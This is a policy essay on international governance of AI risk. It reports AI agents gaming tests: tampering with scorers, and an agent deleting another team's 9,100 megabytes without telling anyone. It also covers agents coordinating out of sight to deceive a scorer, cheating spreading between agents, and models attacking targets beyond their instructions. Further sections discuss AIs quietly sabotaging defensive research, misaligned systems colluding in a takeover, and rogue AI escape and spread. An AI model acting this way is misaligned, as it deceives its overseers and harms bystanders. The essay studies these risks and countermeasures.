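International law places a duty on the state where cross-border harm begins. The best-known source of this duty is a dispute about a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulfur fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state's territory, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal limited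 how the smelter could operate. Courts have since developed this into a general duty of due diligence. A state must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to others from its territory, but doesn't have to guarantee that none occurs.

For AI, the rule would give an injured state grounds to ask what the other government had done beforehand, such as whether it had required testing or acted on a warning. A government that knew a laboratory was running dangerous models on the open internet and did nothing would have a weak defense.

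Enforcement would be much harder than in the Trail case, where the fumes came from one smelter and travelled down one valley. If a criminal in a third country alters a Chinese or American open-weight model and attacks a Brazilian bank, Brazil would have to prove which model the criminal used and that the harm would not have occurred without its release. Brazil would also need a court with jurisdiction. Canada agreed to arbitrate the Trail case, but neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The main attempt to write the duty down for hazardous activities, a set of draft articles from 2001, covers only harm through "physical consequences", which might include a blackout caused by software but probably not the theft of a database. The Trail case also took more than a decade, and a process that slow would be of little use to a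 government trying to stop an imminent release.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has the narrower aim of giving neighboring states time to check food and warn the public. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government did not tell its neighbors. The alarm came two days later from a Swedish nuclear plant, where monitors found radiation on a worker's shoes. The convention, adopted that September, requires a country to report at once any accident whose radiation could affect another state, including what happened, when and where.

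An AI equivalent of the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents could have shortened the weeks between the discovery and disclosure of some of the 2026 incidents, but not the months before, when the developers themselves hadn't noticed them. Neighboring states can also detect radiation that no one reports, whereas an AI intrusion may look like any other hacker's or go unnoticed. A prompt report about an AI accident might also reveal an unpatched flaw to attackers, so the details would sometimes have to wait. States would probably want to exempt their armies, as the 1986 convention leaves the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

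Neither instrument would forbid a reckless deployment. The Chernobyl convention doesn't make reactors safer, and states negotiated a separate treaty on nuclear safety eight years later.

### Whether states' own caution is enough

One might reply that other governments don't need to forbid anything, because no state wants to lose control of its own weapons or see its own hospitals hacked. Some evidence supports this: Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 without being ordered to by a foreign government, the US government took a leading American product off the market for more than two weeks, and China agreed to human control over nuclear use without getting much in return.

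Self-interest gives a country good reason for caution to the extent that the country itself would suffer the harm. Suppose delaying a release would do a country 10 units of harm and prevent an expected 40 units worldwide. If half of the prevented harm would have fallen on that country, the delay spares it 20 units, and self-interest favors waiting. If only a fifth would have, the delay spares it 8, and self-interest favors releasing at once, even though the world as a whole would be 30 units better off with the delay. This reason for caution is strongest for accidental nuclear war, which would devastate the country that started it. It is weaker for releasing open weights, because the developer and its home country get much of the commercial benefit while attackers can use the model anywhere.

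A state's self-interest can't protect its neighbors from a danger that the state hasn't recognized, and pressure to hurry makes dangers easier to overlook. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to avoid the Chernobyl accident, which hurt its own people most. Engineers had seen in 1983 that the reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it, but nobody corrected the design before the explosion. The developers in the 2026 incidents didn't want their models to attack outsiders either. Anthropic didn't know that its test environments were connected to the internet, and OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw.

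### American decisions seen from Beijing and from middle powers

Every model in the testing incidents was American. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) gave Chinese readers a factual account, including Google's statements that the companies suffered no damage and that the model was not misaligned. A Chinese official cannot check either statement. Anthropic gave an outside evaluator, METR, broad access to its records, but METR is also American, and Anthropic chose it.

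The precautions can also look threatening to the Chinese government. Organizations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the company's restricted model, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. To an American, the restriction kept a dangerous tool from criminals, but a Chinese official might see a rival's companies learning of thousands of flaws before anyone else, with no assurance that they would share every flaw or that American intelligence agencies wouldn't see the list. The June order did nothing to ease that worry, since it restricted foreigners' access and left Anthropic free to keep the models.

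Middle powers have some of the same problems without frontier developers of their own. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the June order applied to allies too. When the government began letting Mythos 5 back into use, it started with American organizations that run or protect critical infrastructure, so a Canadian or Japanese power company had to wait. Such countries can't easily plan for the next order. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it.

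A country can respond by relying more on open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off. Many of the best are Chinese, and RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, warned that the American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. A middle power that switched to open-weight models would be at less risk of suddenly losing access, but responsibility for safeguards would pass to whoever ran the models, including thousands of domestic companies with little experience of that work.

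## Misaligned AI systems developed abroad

A reckless government still has aims that its neighbors can guess at, and most of its weapons do what it orders. A misaligned AI system may ignore its own government's orders, so threatening that government or making concessions to it may change nothing. Suppose one party has aligned its own AI systems but a developer in another country has not. In the earlier formula, a is then zero for the careful party but b is not, so that party's safety depends on the quality of its defenses (d).

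The harm could be as limited as the break-ins during the 2026 tests, but most of the debate concerns a takeover, in which AI systems gain so much control over governments, armies and industry that people can no longer stop them. A party that survives a cyberattack can repair its defenses before the next one, but it would not be able to do so after a takeover.

### How much alignment varies between developers

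The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the American security company Gray Swan, gives some idea of how much AI systems differ. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone.

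| Models | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX's AI division) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot and the American company Nvidia were among the worst for cheating, and that the two models that cheated most were American. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to how often a model cheats. The developer's other models may not be a much better guide, since Google's cheating rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The margins of error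 are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is hard to attribute to chance.

An agent that cheats on a task would not necessarily seize power, but the two behaviors may be related. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. A low score still offers little reassurance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier relative of Gray Swan's best performer attacked targets outside its instructions more often than older OpenAI models did. AISI simulated every action and switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so its result shows what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see. AISI also treats its cheating rates as lower bounds,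 because the automated monitor that reads the transcripts misses some cases.

The tracker also tests whether outsiders can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% of the time against an Nvidia model. Google's newest models were among the most resistant, although they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This test measures security more than alignment, but the difference may not matter much to a neighboring country, because an agent with harmless aims can do harm once someone else controls it.

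Gray Swan does not test the systems that a foreign government would most want to know about, such as models that a laboratory uses only internally or that an army has retrained. It pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to developers. No comparable outside organization tests military models and publishes the results.

### Whether a defender in second place could keep up

In July 2025 Buterin argued for defense in an essay on *AI 2027*, a scenario that five writers had published that April. In one of the scenario's two endings, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and wrongly believes the resulting AI is aligned. A Chinese company, DeepCent, also has a misaligned AI. The two systems persuade their governments to trust a successor they design together, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

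Buterin objected that the leading AI in this story becomes enormously more powerful while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps by then. He judged that none of the tools a hostile AI might use (biology, hacking and persuasion) was sure to succeed. He expected a biological war against an AI to be extremely dangerous, but thought that many people could survive it and fight back.

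Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied to Vitalik Buterin's essay on the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the scenario's writers, conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could foil any particular plan of attack. But he feared that a defender six months behind would lose, because the stronger system could think of a strategy that the weaker one had missed or could sabotage its countermeasures. He would find it more reassuring to have several American companies within three months of the leader, provided at least one had an aligned AI. He thought this unlikely, since the extra work of aligning a system would probably set a company back by more than three months.

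Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeovers at the research group Forethought, replied that six months is short compared with the years it takes to build physical infrastructure, for a takeover as much as for defense. It helps to separate the different delays here. Let L be the misaligned system's lead, T the time it needs to prepare a takeover, and D the time the defender needs to install its defenses. A defender that starts only when its own AI has caught up is ready in time if

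L + D < T

If a misaligned AI has a 6-month lead over the defender's AI, defenses that take 24 months to install are ready after 30 months. That is soon enough if the takeover needs 36 months of preparation, but too late if it needs 24. Slow construction helps the defender only if it delays the attack more than the defense. If both take equally long, any lead lets the attacker finish first. Starting early helps in either case. A defender that began a year before its AI caught up, and could work as fast with its weaker AI, would be ready after 18 months.

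The six-month figure therefore matters less than the exchange suggests, and T is the main point of disagreement. Davidson's reply works best against an AI that has to build weapons or robots first, and less well against one that gains power by winning people's trust. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario explaining how misaligned systems could fail to take over once political and corporate leaders trust them, and predicted that this would be difficult. Air filters would not help against an AI that already advises the president and runs the defense ministry's computers. A foreign government would have trouble noticing this kind of takeover, which might look like an ordinary change in the other country's policy.

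It is also unclear whether defenders would start early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encourage before they became a problem. One missing product is weak evidence, and there is at least one counterexample in Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a powerful model for finding software flaws before comparable open-weight models existed. But software companies can ship a fix overnight, while refitting a country's buildings takes money, electricians and, usually, a public that already believes in the danger.

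By one of the measures cited earlier, the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the leading American model by about three months in December 2026, close to the gap that Kokotajlo found more hopeful. If AI were automating its own development, as in *AI 2027*, a three-month lead would matter much more, because the leader could improve more in that time than it now does in years.

### If the strongest systems are all misaligned

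Abram Demski, who researches the theory of AI agents, raised a more basic objection. In the scenario, AI systems would develop all the new defensive technologies, and the best of these systems would be allied with one another. They could fail to invent an air filter or security program that stood in their way, or produce a poor version of it. Demski added that even having hundreds of leading companies might not solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

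The similarity of developers' alignment methods affects the risk of a takeover. Suppose four leading developers each have a 50% chance of aligning their system. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 94%, but the probability that all four do is only 6%. If their methods are so alike that they succeed or fail together, both probabilities are 50%.

Davidson thinks one aligned defender is enough, which favors having several independent developers, and saw this as a reason not to merge them into a single project. Those who think one misaligned system is enough for disaster should prefer fewer developers or a strict common standard. Kokotajlo also opposed relying on a single all-powerful AI, but preferred international regulation, arguing that it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage over defenders.

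#### Whether anyone would notice sabotaged defenses

Davidson doubted that an AI could neglect defensive research without being detected. A company might ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive technologies and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed a good idea that the AI left out, this would be evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI against holding back.

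Kokotajlo replied that an AI could put visible effort into many defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Its overseers would then have to distinguish a harmful omission from a reasonable difference of opinion. Kokotajlo compared this to the public's position toward OpenAI in 2025. Outside experts could have listed reforms to keep the company from gaining too much power, most of which OpenAI would not have been carrying out, but people did not agree that this proved bad intentions. The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison too pessimistic, because a company has more power over its own AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted it and worried mainly about competitors, terrorists and China.

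A party that rents a foreign AI can compare its ideas with those of experts, but can't retrain the AI if the comparison looks suspicious. A middle power without frontier developers may have no source other than foreign AI for advanced vaccine designs or security software. It could buy from two countries and compare the products. This would offer some protection if the two AI systems had different flaws, but very little if they had the same ones.

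#### Whether misaligned systems would cooperate

Finnveden also argued that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably be willing and able to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. If this is right, a party can't count on dangerous AI systems to restrain each other.

There is some evidence that bad behavior can spread among today's agents, though none that they would plan a takeover together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone did so 94% of the time after seeing the record of a teammate's successful cheat. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated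 again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An agent risks little by copying a shortcut, but conspiring against its developer would risk discovery. A closer parallel to such a conspiracy is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. But these agents all came from one company and were trying to pass the same test. Systems from rival countries might have less in common, and each would have to account for the risk of betrayal.

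Vaid's results give the careful party a reason not to treat alignment as a fixed property of its own systems. Its agents may have to trade, negotiate or write software with agents from abroad, and a model that behaves well in the laboratory may behave worse around them. Developers could test for this in advance by mixing their own agents with badly behaved ones.

One commenter, GideonF, suggested that humans might instead turn the misaligned systems against each other. If three of them would otherwise split the universe's reachable resources equally, humans could offer one of them 80% for help against the other two. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answered that humans could neither check nor enforce such a deal, and that the AI would break it once it no longer needed them. Any tools the AI supplied for checking its honesty could also be faulty. Finnveden thought the idea possible but doubted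 that humanity would make a credible offer of that size. An aligned superintelligence might be able to enforce a deal where humans could not. *AI 2027* describes such a deal in its other ending, between an aligned American AI and a misaligned Chinese one. That ending depends on the aligned system having the stronger position.

### What the law allows a defensive AI to do abroad

Buterin preferred defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because hunting threats everywhere seemed to require one dominant power. Kokotajlo agreed that armor is better where feasible, but societies control murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armor. Hunting a misaligned system abroad means interfering with computers in another country, and what the law allows depends on who operates the defensive AI.

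| Operator | What it may do at home | What limits it abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Breaking into someone else's machines is usually a crime, even if they are the source of an attack |
| Police force | Act once someone has broken the law | Its authority ends at the border |
| Army | Normally little against its own citizens | Other states may treat its operations as acts of war |
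| Intelligence service | Whatever national law allows it in secret | Discovery may cause retaliation |
| Government | Pass new laws and use emergency powers | Its laws do not bind another state |

Police can do a fair amount within these limits. In 2021 the FBI obtained a court order to remove malicious software from hundreds of privately owned American mail servers without asking the owners first. French police went further in 2019, when they took control of a server in France that criminals were using to run Retadup, a malicious program on computers around the world, and used it to make the infected machines delete the program. This cleaned more than 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America, and the other governments do not seem to have complained. Those governments might have reacted differently if the program had belonged to their own leading AI company.

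Defenders' options against a misaligned AI abroad depend partly on its owner's attitude. If a foreign laboratory knows it has lost control of a system, it will probably welcome help, and its government can invite the defenders in. But the laboratory may believe its AI is working normally, or may want it to gain power. Outsiders who shut it down would then be attacking the property of a foreign company, perhaps one that works for the military. International law allows force in self-defense against an armed attack, and it excuses some other breaches when a state faces grave and imminent peril, but both rules are hard to apply to a danger that the other government denies. Preventive sabotage, which would destroy a foreign AI project before it does anything harmful, is even harder to justify.

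A misaligned system might stay within the law until very late. It could earn money, give popular advice and take on more and more official work, and the police would have no crime to investigate. A government could ban AI from such positions at home, but not in another country.

A hostile AI can steal money or run copies of itself on hacked machines, but the defender can buy computers openly, ask banks and hospitals for their records, and call on the public for help. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably act even if the law forbade it. It would still have to consider how the other country would respond, since a nuclear power may retaliate even if the operation is legal. Legal limits therefore constrain companies and the police most, while the risk of war probably constrains armies and intelligence services more than the law does.

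Each operator's defensive AI would also have to be reliably aligned, and the more authority it has, the more damage it could do if it isn't. An army that lets its AI attack foreign systems within seconds exposes other countries to the risk of a misaligned AI developed abroad.

### Whether losing in one domain is enough to lose everything

Some pessimists claim that if a hostile AI can win in just one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, such as biology, hacking or persuasion, defenses in all the other domains are worthless. The overall defense would then be only as strong as its weakest part.

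The claim is true, but mainly by definition. If success in a domain is sufficient for a takeover, nothing else could have prevented it. This doesn't show that any such domain exists. Buterin's argument about biological weapons can be read as a denial that biology is one. An engineered disease might kill a great many people, but the AI would still have to defeat the survivors, keep its power stations running and prevent anyone from building a rival.

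A takeover may also need several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. For instance, a system might have to escape from its developer, copy itself to other computers and gain control of a powerful weapon before it could blackmail a government. If there are five routes to a takeover and the defenses have an 80% chance of blocking each one, the chance that at least one route works is 67%. But if each route has three steps and the defenses have an 80% chance of blocking each step, the chance falls to about 4%.

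This calculation relies on assumptions that favor the defender. It assumes that failures are independent, but a skilled hacker's abilities would help with several steps. It also assumes that the AI tries each route only once, but the AI could try many times if nobody noticed its failures. Finally, it includes only the five routes that people have thought of. Demski expected a misaligned superintelligence to choose a method better than any plan people could come up with, which would mean that the most dangerous route has no defenses.

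The single-domain claim is therefore most convincing for a system far more intelligent than its opponents. Against a system roughly as capable as the people and AI tools opposing it, layered defenses should work reasonably well, and d could be quite high.

### RAND's exercise on an AI that is already spreading

A misaligned system may act before it is sure of winning. If its developer replaces models every few months, it could be deleted while it waits, and it might prefer a small chance of success to none. It might also overestimate its own abilities. Defenders would then face a weaker opponent, but it would already have spread to computers in many countries.

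*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports how 50 people handled a simulated AI crisis in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, each time with a different group playing senior American officials advising the president. In the first stage, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second stage, set a week later, the officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

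All four groups tried to work out who was behind the first attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they would see the attack as an act of war and want to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they would want a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before it spread. The participants considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly prepare to confront China at sea while asking it for close technical cooperation.

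The Chinese government would have the same problem. If robots began killing people in Shanghai, it might suspect an American attack, and any American military preparations would seem to confirm the suspicion. Each government could thus make the other more likely to mistake the actions of misaligned AI for an enemy attack.

Taking time to find out who was responsible could also be dangerous. If the number of compromised computers doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many by the second stage, a week after the first. Participants therefore looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

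A government can take most of these steps alone, but the participants judged the United States poorly prepared for them. They did not know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down without shutting down everything else. Many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would need. Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second stage, and they emphasized preparing backup systems, secure communications and a detailed plan beforehand. All four groups also wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI.

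The exercise can't show how likely such an event is, because RAND wrote the loss of control into the scenario. Its results also don't represent the views of government as a whole, since only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and one group of twelve included only one official. The exercise probably made attribution easier than it would be in reality, because the players received a confirmed answer after a week. A real government might have only an intelligence estimate, and a foreign laboratory that suspected its own model might be slow to admit it.

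A country that removed a rogue AI from every computer on its territory could still be reinfected from abroad. The Conficker worm was still on some 400,000 computers in 2015, seven years after it appeared, although Microsoft had published a patch before the worm began to spread. Eradicating a rogue AI, like eradicating polio, depends on the country that does least. But a large AI model needs far more computing power than a worm, so fewer computers could run it. Most of the suitable computers are in the United States, which could search many of them without asking another government. Brazil or Japan would depend much more on what the US government did.

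### Emergency measures of last resort

A government that could not remove a rogue AI from computers one at a time might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a global internet shutdown, and specialized "tool AI" that would fight the rogue system. Vermeer, a RAND scientist, chose measures that a party could in principle take quickly and on its own. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of them is reliable or effective, and each could do catastrophic damage to others.

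An electromagnetic pulse is meant to damage electronics over a wide area, including the computers that run the AI. An American nuclear test above the Pacific in 1962 showed that the effect is real but erratic, putting out some of the streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and damaging several satellites. Nobody can be confident that a pulse would disable every copy of a system spread across thousands of buildings, some of which have shielding. The same pulse could cut off power to hospitals and water pumps in countries that had nothing to do with the AI. A rival that detected the launch or the explosion might also mistake it for the start of a nuclear war, and Deep News lists nuclear retaliation among the dangers.

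No single organization can shut down the whole internet, because thousands of separately owned networks route traffic around any gap. Governments can do more within their own borders. Egypt cut off almost all of its internet for five days in 2011 by giving orders to a few providers, and the OECD estimated the cost at $90 million or more. A global shutdown would need similar orders in nearly every country at about the same time. It would interrupt payments, deliveries, medical care and the communications people would need to coordinate their response. Meanwhile, copies of the AI could keep running inside data centers and on private networks.

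A country could instead disconnect only its own networks from the rest of the world. This would be easier for China, whose government already controls the main connections, than for the United States or a small trading country. It would keep out new copies of a misaligned AI but do nothing about those already inside.

Tool AI is the least destructive of the three if it works. It would have to find a hostile system on other people's computers and remove it, or compete with it for computing power, and it would need to spread quickly to keep up. The Welchia worm, released in 2003, was a much simpler precedent. It deleted another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch on the computers it entered, but it produced so much traffic that it clogged many of the networks it was supposed to clean, including the US Navy's. A tool AI capable of beating a rogue AI would be harder to test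 and recall than Welchia was, and its makers would have to be sure that it was aligned. Foreign governments would have little reason to believe them, since a second AI breaking into their computers would look much like the first.

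## Attacks on infrastructure that everyone shares

A hostile AI system would move between countries over cables, software and online services that rivals share. Ordinary hackers use the same routes, and accidents can spread along them too. A country may therefore be harmed even if neither its own computers nor its rival's played any part in causing the problem.

### What rivals share, and who controls it

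| Shared system | Who controls it | What one party can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea cables | Private companies and consortia | Connect to several cables on different coasts, and keep satellite links | A long new cable can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and satellites carry far less data |
| Internet routing and naming | Tens of thousands of separate networks, with a nonprofit that coordinates names | Sign its own routes, and use two naming providers | Cheap, but signatures work only if other networks check them |
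| Satellite navigation | The US, Russia, China and the European Union each run a system | Use receivers that read several systems, and keep accurate clocks and ground transmitters | Equipment that sits idle most of the time |
| Open-source software | Its maintainers, many of them volunteers | List the components it uses, and repair its own copies | Staff to look after a private version |
| Cloud services | A few large companies | Keep copies elsewhere and practice switching | Paying for much of the same capacity twice |
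| Encryption standards | Standards bodies, then everyone who writes or runs software | Upgrade its own systems | It may lose contact with partners who have not upgraded |

Spare capacity protects well against breaks in undersea cables. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and the main island waited five weeks for a repair. A country with ten cables might have little disruption from one break. Anchors and fishing gear cause most of the world's 150 to 200 cable faults a year. AI gives a saboteur no obvious advantage in cutting a cable.

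Routing is harder for one party to protect alone. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and many still accept these announcements without checking them. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. A network in Hong Kong passed the announcement on, and YouTube became unreachable from much of the world for about two hours. The outage didn't result from a mistake by YouTube, and spare servers would not have helped.

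Satellite navigation systems also supply the time to power grids, telephone networks and stock exchanges. In January 2016, an error during the retirement of one American GPS satellite threw some time signals off by 13 microseconds, which set off alarms in telephone networks for about 12 hours. A 2017 study for the British government estimated that losing satellite navigation for five days would cost Britain £5.2 billion.

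A flaw in an open-source component is present in every product that contains the component, sometimes without the manufacturer's knowledge. Someone spent over two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, and in 2024 added a back door to it. A Microsoft engineer found the back door by chance while investigating why logins took half a second too long, before most users had installed the compromised version.

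A cloud failure spreads to every customer that has no alternative. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's automated software in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, British banks and Britain's tax authority. A weakness in an encryption standard is already present in every system that uses the standard.

A party can also disconnect from a shared system in an emergency, but it then loses the service anyway. An emergency internet shutdown has the same drawback on a larger scale.

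### NotPetya and its bystanders

On June 27, 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine through M.E.Doc, a program that Ukrainian companies use for their taxes. They had broken into the small company that makes it and used the program's update system to deliver NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. Many foreign companies with an office in Ukraine had M.E.Doc on at least one computer, and NotPetya spread from there through their worldwide networks.

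The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. The American drug company Merck lost about $870 million. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It recovered a vital directory of its network only because a power cut had disconnected one server in Ghana before the malware could reach it. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, was also a victim.

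A careful company could have done a lot to protect itself. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw in Windows, using an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. Microsoft had published a patch 15 weeks earlier. But patching was not enough, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter patched ones. A company also needed to keep its Ukrainian office on a separate part of the network, limit which passwords worked across the whole company, and store backups offline, which Maersk did only by accident with its server in Ghana.

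These measures would have protected a company's own computers but not its suppliers'. Hospitals that had escaped infection lost a dictation service for weeks because NotPetya had hit Nuance, the company that ran it. Federal Reserve economists later estimated that customers of the infected companies lost about four times as much as the infected companies, and that customers with fewer alternative suppliers suffered more.

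If a company's own risk were divided in that proportion, perfect security on its computers would give it a d of only about 0.2. It could raise d by holding more stock and signing contracts with second suppliers, although those cost money every year and the attack might never come. Better security at its suppliers would also raise d, but a customer can only request it or require it by contract.

### The CrowdStrike failure

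The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of attack. To do this, the program runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file of detection rules that crashed about 8.5 million computers. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already received it could not start normally, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

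CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Doctors in England who couldn't open patients' records went back to paper. China was almost unaffected because few organizations there use CrowdStrike.

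The defenses that would have helped against NotPetya did little against CrowdStrike's faulty update. The victims had bought a security product and kept it up to date. Cautious customers could choose to run an older version of the main program, but this setting didn't apply to detection-rule files, so they received the faulty file along with everyone else. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers delay them.

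A customer could have reduced the damage by running some essential machines on a different operating system, storing recovery keys somewhere other than the computers that crashed, and practicing how to work on paper. Delta's competitors recovered sooner than Delta, which suggests that preparation helped. But none of this would have made the failure less likely, because only CrowdStrike could test the file before sending it.

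Although NotPetya is a reason to install updates quickly, CrowdStrike is a reason to wait and see whether they break anything. Waiting has become riskier now that AI can cheaply turn a published fix into an attack, as it did with Firefox. Waiting also wouldn't have reliably protected against the M.E.Doc updates, because the hackers had been hiding a back door in them since April.

### What AI changed in 2026

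Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that British government tests found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

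Some people doubted that this was such a large change, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and its release had not caused a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence. It found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing attacks that exploit a known flaw, and about seven months ahead of the trend. Its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. The number of reported flaws had jumped, but so had spending on the search, and spending more would have found more flaws with an older model too.

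A model's speed and ease of use may matter as much as its raw ability. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a security executive at Cisco says Mythos scans large amounts of code much faster and helps experts weed out false alarms. Another user found that it needed less detailed instructions than earlier models. Defenders benefit from both, but an attacker with a similar model would also need less skill.

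Governments and companies responded with warnings. In June, the intelligence agencies of the United States and four close allies put the timeline at months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies signed an open letter saying there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The signatories called for collective action to protect hospitals, water plants and other critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Unlike the intelligence agencies, some signatories had a commercial interest in the subject because they sell AI models or security services.

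#### One company's work for everyone

Anthropic put more than $100 million into Project Glasswing without waiting for collective action. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as limited to a few major technology companies. If one of them repairs a flaw in a common operating system, the repair can protect the company's American customers, as well as a hospital in Brazil and a bank in China that do not have to pay or sign anything.

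A second project tried to rule out whole classes of flaw. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the ready-made components programmers use to build larger programs. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. A computer can check each proof step by step. This kind of work used to be extremely slow. For example, experts spent 20 person-years proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a small operating system.

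These projects are the strongest evidence against the view that shared systems need shared agreements. They come close to a case where the best single effort protects everyone. The company that makes the effort has its own reasons to, since it uses much of the same software, and a rival government can't easily stop it from improving code that anyone may edit and copy.

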